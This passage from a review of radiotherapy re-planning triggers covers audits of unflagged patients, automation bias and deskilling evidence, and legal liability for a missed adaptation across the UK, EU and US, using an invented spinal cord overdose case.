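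Shared test data would make this easier. *Standardizing MRI-only radiotherapy commissioning* (2026) provides a benchmark dataset for hospitals that want to calculate dose on synthetic CTs made from MRI. In that project, 37 of 43 pelvic plans and 30 of 39 brain plans met the criteria, so nearly one in five overall did not. A similar dataset for re-planning would need scans from the whole course of treatment, including those of patients who kept their original plan.

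### Auditing the patients nobody flagged

An audit is the most direct way to find patients the trigger missed. Staff choose unflagged patients at random, recalculate the dose on a recent scan, and have a clinician who has not seen the model's output decide whether the plan is still acceptable.

The audit sample has to be fairly large. If 5% of unflagged patients have a failed plan, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, so a clean audit of that size is weak evidence that the trigger isn't missing patients. A sample of 60 raises the chance to 95%. If the rate is 1%, reaching 95% takes about 300 patients, roughly two years' worth of unflagged patients in the department of 200.

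An audit at mid-course can still help the patient, but it will miss patients who change later, so some of the sample should come from the final weeks. The audit should also not rely on the same software as the trigger. If both use the same registration, an error in it is likely to produce the same wrong result in both.

A department that automated dose calculation could check every unflagged patient instead of a sample. The Leuven group described earlier has automated this calculation on the daily CBCTs of lung cancer patients, and Callens presents it as a way to monitor dose throughout treatment. Checking everyone makes more sense than an audit for the spinal cord, where a miss could be disastrous and sampling would probably not find it in time. The automated calculation would still have the errors Malone describes, so staff would need to check some of its results by hand.

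### Updates and breakdowns

After a software update, a department can run the new version on a fixed set of past patients and compare its flags with the old ones. The set should include patients close to the threshold, because their flags will be the first to change if the outlines shift slightly. The comparison takes hours, rather than the months needed to notice a change in the flag rate.

A new scanner is harder to test because the stored scans all come from the old one. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* treats a new scanner model as a major change that requires comprehensive re-validation, and suggests processing the same slides on both systems. Radiotherapy staff cannot repeat scans as freely, since each extra CBCT exposes the patient to more radiation. A more practical approach would be to calculate the dose for every patient,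 flagged or not, in the first weeks on the new scanner, and have staff review all the scans until the results look normal.

Departments also need to decide in advance when to switch a model off. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends "stop rules" and a named owner for monitoring, and warns that without them a model may stay in use while its accuracy declines unnoticed. For a re-planning trigger, the rule might be to switch the model off after one missed spinal cord overdose, or after two failed plans in an audit of 60 unflagged patients.

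A trigger that sends only flags gives no sign that it has stopped working, because a day without flags looks the same whether every patient is fine or the software has crashed. Staff should therefore get a daily list of every patient on treatment, with the time of each patient's last successful assessment. Treatment continues when the model is off or the server is down, so staff have to check for changes themselves that day. The obvious fallback is the traffic-light protocol that many therapists already use.

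## What happens to clinicians' skill and attention once a model reads first?

When a trigger breaks down, staff have to go back to judging scans by eye, which protects patients only if they still do it well. A model that reads the scans first could weaken their judgement in four ways.

| Effect | Example in re-planning | What would reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation bias | A therapist notices a loose mask but lets it pass because the software raised no flag | Hiding the model's output |
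| Reduced attention | A therapist lines up the bones and barely looks at the soft tissue, because the software is checking it | Knowing that no software is checking |
| Deskilling | The server is down, and an experienced therapist overlooks a change she would once have caught | Practice |
| Lost training | A new therapist has never had to find a change without a flag | Training from the beginning |

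A search up to October 2026 found no study of whether staff who use a model get worse at deciding when to re-plan. The closest radiotherapy studies look at how doctors correct outlines drawn by software and respond to its advice on dose.

### How far doctors correct a wrong outline

In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) tested 13 physicians at University Hospital Essen in Germany on scans from ten bladder cancer sessions. Each physician saw two CBCTs from the same session side by side, one with the approved target volume and the other with an outline that software had transferred from the first. The physician had to correct the transferred outline so that it enclosed the same anatomy.

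The researchers planned for each physician to see every session over three visits, with outlines from two kinds of deformable registration and from a plain copy, without knowing which was which. They measured the parts of the outline where the two registration methods differed by more than 5 mm, and used nearby landmarks such as the pubic bone to establish the right position.

On average, 70% of the error remained after correction, so an outline 10 mm out would end up about 7 mm out. The best physician left 43% of the error and the worst corrected none of it. Physicians with more than two years of contouring experience left 12 to 13 percentage points less of the error than the beginners. The physicians saw that something was wrong, because in 119 of 169 comparisons they made larger corrections to the outline from the worse registration method. But in 151 of the 169, that outline was still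 the worse one afterwards.

Guberina and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, but there may be other causes. The 70% figure includes the plain copies, so physicians may stay close to any outline they start from. Nobody drew the outlines from scratch for comparison, and some of the remaining error may arise because the edge of the target is hard to see on a CBCT.

An older study, *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool for male pelvis CT*, found no such effect. Four oncologists judged 96 structures and accepted 89 of the edited automatic outlines and 85 of the manual ones (P = 0.39). But they were judging whether an outline was acceptable, and two acceptable outlines can differ by several millimetres.

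Doctors often have good reason to leave an automatic outline alone. In *Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory for Clinically Deployed Thoracic Radiotherapy Auto-Contouring* (2026), 17 radiation oncologists outlined chest scans with and without AI. The experts left 65.7% of the AI's outlines unedited, and all 17 doctors were faster and more accurate with it. Average accuracy can rise even if doctors fail to correct the few badly wrong outlines.

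### Advice on dose in mid-course

The closest thing to a reader study of re-planning advice examined a different change to the plan, the dose per session. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) asked doctors to choose this dose for the rest of a patient's treatment, based on how the cancer and the patient had responded so far. The doctors entered a decision, saw the software's recommendation, and then entered a final decision.

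After seeing the software's recommendation, doctors changed 41 of 72 decisions for lung cancer (57%) and 34 of 72 for liver cancer (47%), mostly towards what it recommended. They tended to move more when their first choice was further from the recommendation, and they followed it more closely when they trusted it more. Two of the nine doctors who assessed the lung patients never changed their minds. These results show that software can influence a treatment decision halfway through the course, though not necessarily for the worse.

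### When the software misses a cancer

The best evidence on how clinicians respond when software fails to flag a patient comes from mammography. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, published in July 2026. Ten readers assessed 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the tool missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the tool and 39% with it.

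Eye tracking showed that the readers also looked a little less carefully at the missed cancers, fixing their gaze 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. These differences seem too small to explain such a large loss of sensitivity. Readers may often have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it, which would be automation bias more than reduced attention.

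The study is small, and the tool missed 14 of 40 cancers, probably far more than it would miss in routine use. Every reader worked without AI first, so the order could have affected the results.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested scores from a supposed AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 test mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct score for 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

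Chen's team recommends setting these tools to miss as few cancers as possible, because readers can dismiss false alarms. The readers in Nottingham did dismiss them more often with the tool than without it. But in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms misled inexperienced readers, who rated 63% of the brain scans with false alarms as unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. A department that sets a re-planning trigger to flag more patients should therefore not rely on its newest staff to reject the false alarms.

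### Does unaided performance get worse?

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Because of a trial, they used it only on some days. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

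Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5), and it persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

AI may not be the only reason the doctors did worse without it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned that other factors might have influenced the result. Workload may be one. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may have been different and the doctors more tired. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients,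 a lower rate than before they had it, which would be surprising if the only change had been that they did worse without AI.

Budzyń and colleagues also argue that a drift in performance unrelated to AI is unlikely, because experienced doctors' skills rarely change much in so short a period. But by the same reasoning, these doctors, who had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, are unlikely to have lost their skill in three months. Reduced attention seems a better explanation. In their published reply to critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say they meant the study to generate hypotheses, not settle the question.

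A Norwegian trial found that AI use had no lasting effect on the share of colonoscopy patients in whom doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
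| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, detection did not differ significantly between the first and last phases in either group. For experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% CI 0.76 to 1.12). A lasting fall as large as the one in the Polish study (0.69) is therefore unlikely, although the two studies measured detection differently.

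Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The effect may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. Unfortunately, a day when a department's re-planning server is down is closer to the Polish situation, because therapists would have used the trigger the day before and would expect it back the next day.

The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may have improved with time anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

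### What carries over to re-planning

Unlike in these tasks, staff involved in re-planning see the patient many times. A missed growth may stay in the bowel for years, whereas a therapist who overlooks a loose mask on Monday can notice it on Tuesday. But repetition doesn't fully compensate for reduced attention. Suppose a therapist has a 10% chance of noticing a change at any one session, and so a 79% chance of noticing it at least once over 15 sessions. If relying on a model halves the chance per session to 5%, the overall chance falls to 54%, and the average wait to notice the change doubles from 10 sessions to 20. The real loss could be greater, because a therapist who has seen no flag for two weeks may become more confident that nothing is wrong.

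The team may also offer less protection than it seems to, because in a chain of review like London's, nobody else considers a patient if neither the therapist nor the software flags them. Staff who review only flagged patients also see an unusually high share who need a new plan. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a similar concentration of cancers could shift a radiologist's threshold without the radiologist realising. Staff might become readier to re-plan, or might start to see moderate changes as mild.

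Deskilling would also be harder to detect in re-planning than in colonoscopy. Colonoscopy centres can track how often each doctor finds an adenoma, but a re-planning rate also depends on staffing and on the trigger. Suppose therapists catch 80% of the patients who need a new plan, and this falls by about a fifth, as adenoma detection did in Poland, to 63%. A study would need about 107 such patients before the model's introduction and as many afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. A department with 20 such patients a year would need more than ten years to collect the data.

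Therapists would still get some practice at reading scans, because they have to look at the scan to position the patient. A tool that only flags visible change also leaves them to judge whether the change matters, while one that calculates the dose and recommends a new plan takes over more of that judgement.

### Therapists who have never worked without it

Trainees have no earlier skill to fall back on. In the chest study, AI reduced how often junior doctors consulted a colleague, from 51.6% of cases to 13.5%. This saves senior doctors' time, but juniors learn from those conversations. In *Contouring in transition*, a survey of 163 oncologists and physicists in German-speaking countries, nearly half worried that automatic contouring would weaken residents' understanding of anatomy. *Automation and artificial intelligence in radiation therapy treatment planning* suggests that therapists who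 join after automation may find it particularly hard to learn to recognise when it performs badly.

The little evidence on trainees' later performance is more encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. But the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. In *Potential of E-Learning Interventions and Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Contouring Skills in Radiotherapy*, AI improved head and neck contours whether or not the doctors had been taught, while teaching improved them for only two organs. This result doesn't show how well the doctors could contour without the tool.

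Trainees get few chances to learn to recognise when a patient needs a new plan. If a department has 20 such patients a year, spread over four treatment machines, a trainee on one machine sees about five. If the software flags four of them first, the trainee has one chance a year to find such a patient unaided.

### When a model's own influence becomes its training data

Staff decisions also become the labels for the next model. Suppose 100 patients need a new plan and the model flags 80 of them. Staff re-plan all 80, plus some of the 20 the model missed. The department then measures the model's sensitivity against the re-planned patients only. The result is higher than the true 80%, because it leaves out patients who needed a new plan but didn't get one.

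| Missed patients whom staff catch | Patients re-planned | Apparent sensitivity | True sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 of 20 | 96 | 83% | 80% |
| 8 of 20 | 88 | 91% | 80% |
| None | 80 | 100% | 80% |

The model appears better when staff look less carefully, because patients whom both miss are recorded as not needing a new plan. If the department retrains the model on these records, and many of those patients lost tissue slowly and steadily, the next model will learn to treat slow, steady loss as safe.

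Asking several clinicians doesn't solve this if they have all seen the model's output. When the Essen researchers combined the 13 physicians' corrected outlines into a consensus, 62% of the original error remained, which was not significantly less than in the individual physicians' outlines. The blind audits described earlier would provide independent labels. Records should also state whether staff had seen the model's result when they decided. Decisions made before the model was introduced are worth keeping too, although they will become less relevant as treatment techniques change.

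### The case for letting the model read first

Therapists' unaided performance is poor in some departments. The contour rule in Calgary did no better than chance, so losing the ability to apply it would do patients little harm. Elsewhere, even a large loss of attention might be worth accepting. In the 2021 London test, therapists caught 27 of the 34 plans that needed action, including seven of the eight that the alert missed. If working with the alert lowered their detection rate on those eight by the same proportion as in the Nottingham mammogram study, they would catch about four. The therapists and the alert together would then catch 30 of the 34, three more than the therapists caught alone, provided that staff acted on every flag.

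A model could also improve staff's judgement by giving them feedback. Therapists often don't find out whether a change they reported affected the dose. If they guessed first and then saw the calculated dose, they might learn which changes matter. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors improved while the AI was on but kept no significant gain afterwards, which suggests that working alongside a model isn't enough. However, the AI marked growths as the doctors worked, so the trial didn't test guessing first.

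van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a reply published under the same title as the Polish study, argue that doctors who practise one task less can put the effort into others. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that people need when the automation is absent or wrong. Most review orders in Brussels led to no further action, so there is time to save. But a department would have to reserve that time for difficult cases, or the ordinary workload would probably absorb it.

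### Keeping staff in practice

Therapists could record their own view before they see the model's. Many already grade patients by a traffic-light protocol, so the software could hide its result until the therapist has entered a colour. At ten seconds a session, this would take about 19 hours a year for 200 patients with 35 sessions each. It probably wouldn't prevent automation bias, since the doctors in Niraula and colleagues' study recorded their own decisions first and still changed about half of them. But therapists would have to look for themselves, and the records would show how often they change their minds. The entries would also be useful labels, particularly those made before a patient's first flag, because after that the therapist already knows the software's result.

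Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another reply to the Polish study, propose periodic sessions without AI for trainees, and van de Sande and colleagues propose them for practising clinicians. Neither letter reports a test of the idea, and the Polish results give reason to doubt it. The doctors in that study did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, far more than any department would schedule as practice, and their detection without AI still seems to have fallen. Unaided sessions may work better if staff know that someone will check their performance. In re-planning, the software could run in the background during these sessions and show its result at the end of the day, so patients would still get the extra check.

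Seeded test cases, in which staff review a past patient whose answer is known, would measure performance more directly. In a similar experiment, reported in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays with sham AI results, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. A department could use past patients whose plans had failed but whom the model had not flagged. It would have to keep these cases off the live treatment list so that nobody acted on them by mistake.

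Such tests can measure a department's performance more reliably than a single therapist's. If a therapist catches 16 of 20 seeded cases in a year, the true rate could be from 56% to 94%. The studies discussed here did not test whether seeded cases keep staff attentive. Seeded cases could at least give a department separate figures for performance with and without the model, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend.

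The display may also help. Dratsch suggested to RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that systems should show the probability of each output, departments should teach users how the system produces its outputs, and users should feel accountable for their decisions. The Lausanne model's display could show how close a patient is to each of its three thresholds, which would give a therapist a reason to look again at an unflagged patient who has passed two of them.

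## Who is legally answerable for a missed adaptation?

In an invented case, a man with throat cancer is due to have 35 sessions. His plan gives the most exposed part of his spinal cord 1.2 Gy per session, or 42 Gy in total, and the department's limit is 48 Gy. In the third week his tumour shrinks, and from session 11 that part of the cord receives 2.0 Gy per session. He has a feeding tube and keeps his weight, so a re-planning trigger that measures the outline of the neck does not flag him. Therapists line up the bones on his scans every day, but the department stopped reviewing the scans weekly when it bought the trigger.

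At session 25, at the end of week five, a physicist covering for a colleague notices the change. The cord has already received 42 Gy, the dose planned for the whole course. Staff make a new plan that brings the dose back to 1.2 Gy per session, and the man finishes treatment with a cord dose of 54 Gy. That is 12 Gy more than planned, compared with a usual rise of 2 to 4 Gy. Fourteen months later his legs become weak, and doctors diagnose radiation damage to the spinal cord.

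The answer may change if the trigger did flag him at session 13 and the oncologist overrode it. It may also change if the manufacturer's threshold would have flagged him then, but the hospital had set a stricter one.

None of the legal sources discussed here cites a decided case about a re-planning model. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, say there are too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. A court would therefore have to apply general rules to new facts, and could reach different answers from those below. Lawsuits eventually followed earlier imaging technologies. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites figures from Cook County, Illinois, where the first lawsuit came more than ten years after ultrasound was introduced, eight years after CT and four years after MRI.

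### What the patient has to prove

In both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice must show that the defendant owed him a duty of care, breached it, and so caused his injury, according to Tacconelli and colleagues. English law has the same elements, and *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* describes a similar test of fault, harm and causation in Romania. In the case where the trigger raised no flag, the claims against each party would look roughly like this:

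| Defendant | Duty | What the patient must prove about the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oncologist | Take reasonable care of the patient throughout the course | A competent oncologist would have checked the scans, or made sure someone did, without waiting for a flag |
| Therapist | Position the patient and report visible change | The change was visible on the images she used, and a competent therapist would have reported it |
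| Physicist | Test and monitor the software | Proper testing would have shown that the trigger misses patients like this one |
| Hospital | Organise treatment safely | An employee was negligent, or it was unreasonable to stop the weekly review |
| Manufacturer | Design the software carefully and warn of its limits | The design or warnings were careless or, under no-fault rules, the product was defective |

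Hindsight may make a breach seem more obvious than it was. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* explains that once someone has pointed out an abnormality on an X-ray, jurors are hard to persuade that a trained radiologist could reasonably have missed it. An expert who knows about the cord injury will probably see the shrinking tumour on the scan from session 13. A fairer test would be to mix that scan with other patients' scans and ask experts which ones they would report.

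The patient also has to show that proper care would have prevented the injury. Suppose a review at session 13 would have produced a new plan by session 16. The cord would have received 12 Gy in the first ten sessions, 10 Gy in the next five and 24 Gy in the last 20, a total of 46 Gy. The miss therefore accounts for 8 of the 12 extra gray. If experts agreed that the risk of this injury is 0.1% at 46 Gy and 1% at 54 Gy (figures invented for the example), about nine in ten patients injured at the higher dose would not have been injured at the lower one. That should be enough to show the miss probably caused the injury.

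Most claims about dry mouth, the most common harm from a missed adaptation, would fail for the same reason. In the earlier example, a new plan lowered the risk of dry mouth from about 45% to 41% under the Dutch formula. Among patients who didn't get the new plan and developed a dry mouth, fewer than one in ten would have avoided it with the plan. A claimant normally has to show that the breach more likely than not caused the harm, so these patients would lose even if the hospital had plainly been careless. Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance of a better outcome, but English courts generally do not in injury claims.

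A defendant might also argue that reporting the change would have made no difference, since few review orders in Brussels led to a new plan. But those orders covered all kinds of change, and a dose calculation for this patient would have shown a serious problem with the cord. In England, a hospital cannot escape liability by proving that its staff would have ignored the report, if ignoring it would have been negligent.

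Some software makes it easier than others for the patient to find out why the trigger missed him. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* warns that when nobody can explain an AI system's output, it is hard to find the cause of a clinical error. An expert could check the Lausanne model's three conditions by hand from the stored neck volumes. With a deep learning model, the expert might only be able to show that the score was too low.

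### Britain: legal roles and incident duties

*The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* give each person involved in an exposure a legal role. The oncologist is normally the "practitioner", who is responsible for deciding whether the exposure's benefits outweigh its risks. Therapists and physicists are usually "operators", who are responsible for each practical task they carry out. Both must have adequate training and follow the procedures set by the employer, usually the hospital.

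The government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017*, updated in 2024, adds that the employer cannot delegate its legal duties. Under the guidance, software that helps operators interpret the outcome of an exposure counts as equipment, and staff may use it to support clinical evaluation, but it "cannot be used autonomously". In the invented case, no person was checking the soft tissue on most days, so the hospital would struggle to show that it had followed this guidance. But the guidance is not binding, and only a court could settle what the regulations require.

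The hospital also has duties once it discovers the overdose. The guidance defines an unintended exposure as one significantly greater than, or different from, what the practitioner intended. The cord dose is therefore judged against the 42 Gy the oncologist intended, even though the machine delivered the approved plan correctly.

Under regulation 8, an employer with reason to believe that a significant unintended exposure may have occurred must investigate immediately. Unless this first investigation rules out such an exposure, the employer must notify the enforcing authority and then arrange a detailed investigation that includes a dose estimate. Its procedures must also ensure that the patient is told of any clinically significant unintended exposure. In England the enforcing authority is the Care Quality Commission, which sets requirements for the detailed report. Whether the hospital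 must notify the Commission depends on the Commission's published criteria, but the hospital's duty to investigate would begin at session 25, long before the patient's legs became weak.

The Society of Radiographers' *Radiation regulations* points out that these regulations are criminal law. A breach can lead to enforcement action or prosecution, but the patient needs a separate civil claim to get compensation.

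He would normally bring that claim against the hospital, which is liable for its employees' negligence and for organising their work unsafely. English courts still start from the 1957 case of Bolam, under which professionals are not negligent if a responsible body of their peers would accept what they did. Since the 1997 case of Bolitho, that accepted practice must also withstand logical analysis.

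Departments differ so much in how they review scans that the hospital could probably find experts to support many different thresholds. The hospital would find it harder to defend relying on a small study from another hospital to stop all review of unflagged patients, especially since professional guidance recommends local testing. The therapist's position may be stronger. If she checked only the bones, as the hospital's procedure required, the patient has a better claim against the hospital for that procedure.

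The patient could also sue the manufacturer. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on the UK and Ireland, says courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable for healthcare AI. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 allows claims for defective products without proof of fault, but it is not settled whether the Act covers software supplied on its own.

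### The European Union: devices, hospitals and dates

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for treatment decisions is a medical device in class IIa or higher. It belongs in class III, the highest risk class, if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A re-planning trigger that covers the spinal cord could arguably belong in class III. The class determines how closely an independent body examines the evidence before the product goes on sale. The manufacturer then has to monitor the product and report serious incidents to the authorities.

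It may be unclear whether missing a patient counts as such an incident. Even a trigger that works as designed misses some patients, so the manufacturer could argue that this miss was an expected error rather than a malfunction. That argument would be weaker if the instructions didn't mention that the trigger can miss changes inside the neck, because inadequate information from the manufacturer can also count as an incident.

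The EU's AI Act will add duties for manufacturers and hospitals, but these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). This is a one-year delay for medical devices.

Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* confirms that medical devices remain subject to the amended Act's high-risk rules as well as the Medical Device Regulation. In March 2026 the European Parliament had proposed moving them, along with other regulated products, to a different part of the Act, as IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* describes. Only certain provisions of the Act apply directly to products listed there. The final text moved machinery to that part, according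 to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*.

From August 2028, Article 14 will require the manufacturer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Article 26 covers "deployers", which here means the hospital. It must:

- follow the manufacturer's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
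- monitor the system in use
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

The power to override an output does little to protect a patient whom the trigger has not flagged. To oversee the trigger properly, the hospital would have to treat each "no flag" as an output and check at least some of them. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also too short for this kind of injury. The hypothetical patient's legs became weak 14 months after the miss was discovered, and a hospital that kept logs for only six months would already have deleted the record of what the software measured.

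Some triggers may remain outside these duties for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendments clarified a grace period for systems already on the market. A high-risk system that a manufacturer began selling before August 2028 generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly.

A breach of the AI Act can lead to fines but does not by itself entitle the patient to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but later withdrew it. Claims against the oncologist or hospital therefore still depend on each country's negligence law.

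### No-fault claims against the manufacturer

The EU rules for suing manufacturers are about to change. The *EU Product Liability Directive* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product subject to no-fault liability, however the manufacturer supplies it. The patient would have to prove that the trigger was defective and that the defect caused his injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

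The new directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software. If the hospital in the invented case had been using its trigger since the summer of 2026, the patient would probably have to rely on the older rules.

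Under the new rules, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Missing a single patient does not prove that a trigger is defective, because nobody can expect it to catch everyone who needs a new plan. The patient would have a better case if the trigger missed far more people than the manufacturer claimed. The patient could also argue that a trigger sold for head and neck cancer should at least check the spinal cord, or warn clearly that it doesn't.

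Such claims require data that only the manufacturer or the hospital holds, but the directive makes them easier to prove. According to the National Law Review, the court will presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. The court can also presume a defect or causation where proof would be excessively difficult. Mondaq's *Defective by design* gives innovative medical devices and machine learning as examples of what could make proof difficult. The patient would still have to show that a defect or causal link was likely, and the manufacturer could try to rebut the presumption. After August 2028, a breach of the AI Act's safety requirements could also help the patient, because the court can presume a defect when a product breaks mandatory rules meant to prevent the harm in question.

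The patient has three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was responsible, according to Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products*. His right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, but the limit can be 25 years for injuries that appear late. The longer limit could matter because spinal cord damage can take months or years to appear.

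A hospital that builds its own re-planning trigger has no outside manufacturer to share liability. The McGill and London models both came from the departments whose patients they assessed. If such a department put its model into routine use, a patient's claim of careless design would be against the hospital.

### The United States: malpractice and the FDA

American malpractice law varies by state, but the patient usually has to persuade a jury that the clinicians failed to take reasonable care. Each side hires its own medical experts, and the jury decides whom to believe. Tacconelli and colleagues explain that in Germany a judge normally relies on a court-appointed expert. An American patient could sue the oncologist personally as well as the hospital, and many oncologists are not hospital employees.

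The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which software needs its permission before sale. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software that clinicians use. The FDA's latest interpretation of this exemption is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January. It replaced a version from earlier that month, which had replaced guidance from 2022.

Software has to meet four conditions to qualify for the exemption. It must:

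- not analyse medical images or signals
- display or analyse medical information
- support a clinician's decision without directing it
- let the clinician check the basis of its recommendation independently.

The FDA counts measuring an image as analysing it, so triggers that measure CBCT scans, like those from Lausanne, London and McGill, would be medical devices in the US. The first example of a device in the FDA's guidance is software that uses a patient's scans to make a radiotherapy plan for a clinician to review. A tool that used only patients' weights recorded at clinic visits might be exempt, since the FDA does not generally treat such occasional measurements as a signal pattern.

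The guidance gives the agency's current thinking and is not binding, but a lawyer could use it to show that the hospital should have foreseen the danger. Its definition of automation bias includes errors of omission, or "failing to act because of not being prompted to do so", which fairly describes what happened in the invented patient's case.

Radiotherapy planning programs are Class II devices, the middle of three risk classes, according to Innolitics' *MUJ · System, Planning, Radiation Therapy Treatment*. Manufacturers can usually get clearance for such a device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Innolitics also describes a contouring and registration program for adaptive therapy that was cleared on bench tests and software checks, without clinical data. If a re-planning trigger were cleared in the same way, a hospital could not learn from the clearance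 how many patients the trigger misses. Clearance would also generally not protect the manufacturer from lawsuits. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed state-law claims over a device that had been cleared as substantially equivalent.

Retraining a model can change which patients it flags. The manufacturer must normally decide whether each update is significant enough to need a new clearance, and an FDA clearance letter for radiotherapy software refers the company to guidance on making that decision. Since the end of 2022, manufacturers have been able to ask the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and how it will handle their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

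A plan for a re-planning trigger might allow retraining on new patients, as long as sensitivity on a fixed test set stayed above 90%. If the trigger missed the invented patient after an update, his lawyers would ask whether the update fell within the plan and passed its tests. If it did, the manufacturer could show that it had followed the agreed process, but the patient could still argue that the test set included too few people like him. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes that the manufacturer planned and assessed in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

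### "The software only supports clinical judgement"

Manufacturers state what a device is for and who should use it. For a re-planning trigger, they will probably say that it supports clinical judgement and does not replace it. This statement helps the manufacturer if the hospital used the trigger for something else, but how much it helps depends heavily on the exact wording.

| Statement in the instructions | Hospital's position after it stopped the weekly review | Manufacturer's position |
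| --- | --- | --- |
| "Use in addition to routine review of every patient's scans" | Weak, because it ignored the instructions | Stronger, unless it knew that hospitals commonly stop the review |
| "Use to select patients for review" | Stronger, because it used the trigger as intended | Weaker, because it has to justify the number of patients the trigger misses |
| "A clinician must review all results" | Unclear, because "results" may or may not include patients without a flag | Unclear for the same reason |

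The last wording is the most likely to cause a dispute. A clinician who reviews every flag may believe she has followed the instructions, while the manufacturer may argue that she should also have reviewed unflagged patients. To avoid this, the manufacturer could state whether someone must still check their scans, and how often.

Such a statement does not exempt the software from regulation. The FDA treats image-based planning software as a device even though a clinician reviews the plan. In the EU, a device's intended purpose depends on the manufacturer's sales material as well as its instructions. A company that advertised its trigger as a way to stop reviewing most patients would struggle to argue that it expected the hospital to review them all. The new Product Liability Directive also takes reasonably foreseeable use into account, and a manufacturer cannot use a contract with the hospital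 to exclude its liability to an injured patient.

Despite the statement, the patient would still have to prove that the oncologist acted unreasonably, not just that the software was wrong. If the oncologist had no access to the trigger's measurements, and the hospital had not assigned the scans to anyone, it would be hard to say what judgement the oncologist was supposed to exercise.

### If the oncologist overrode the flag

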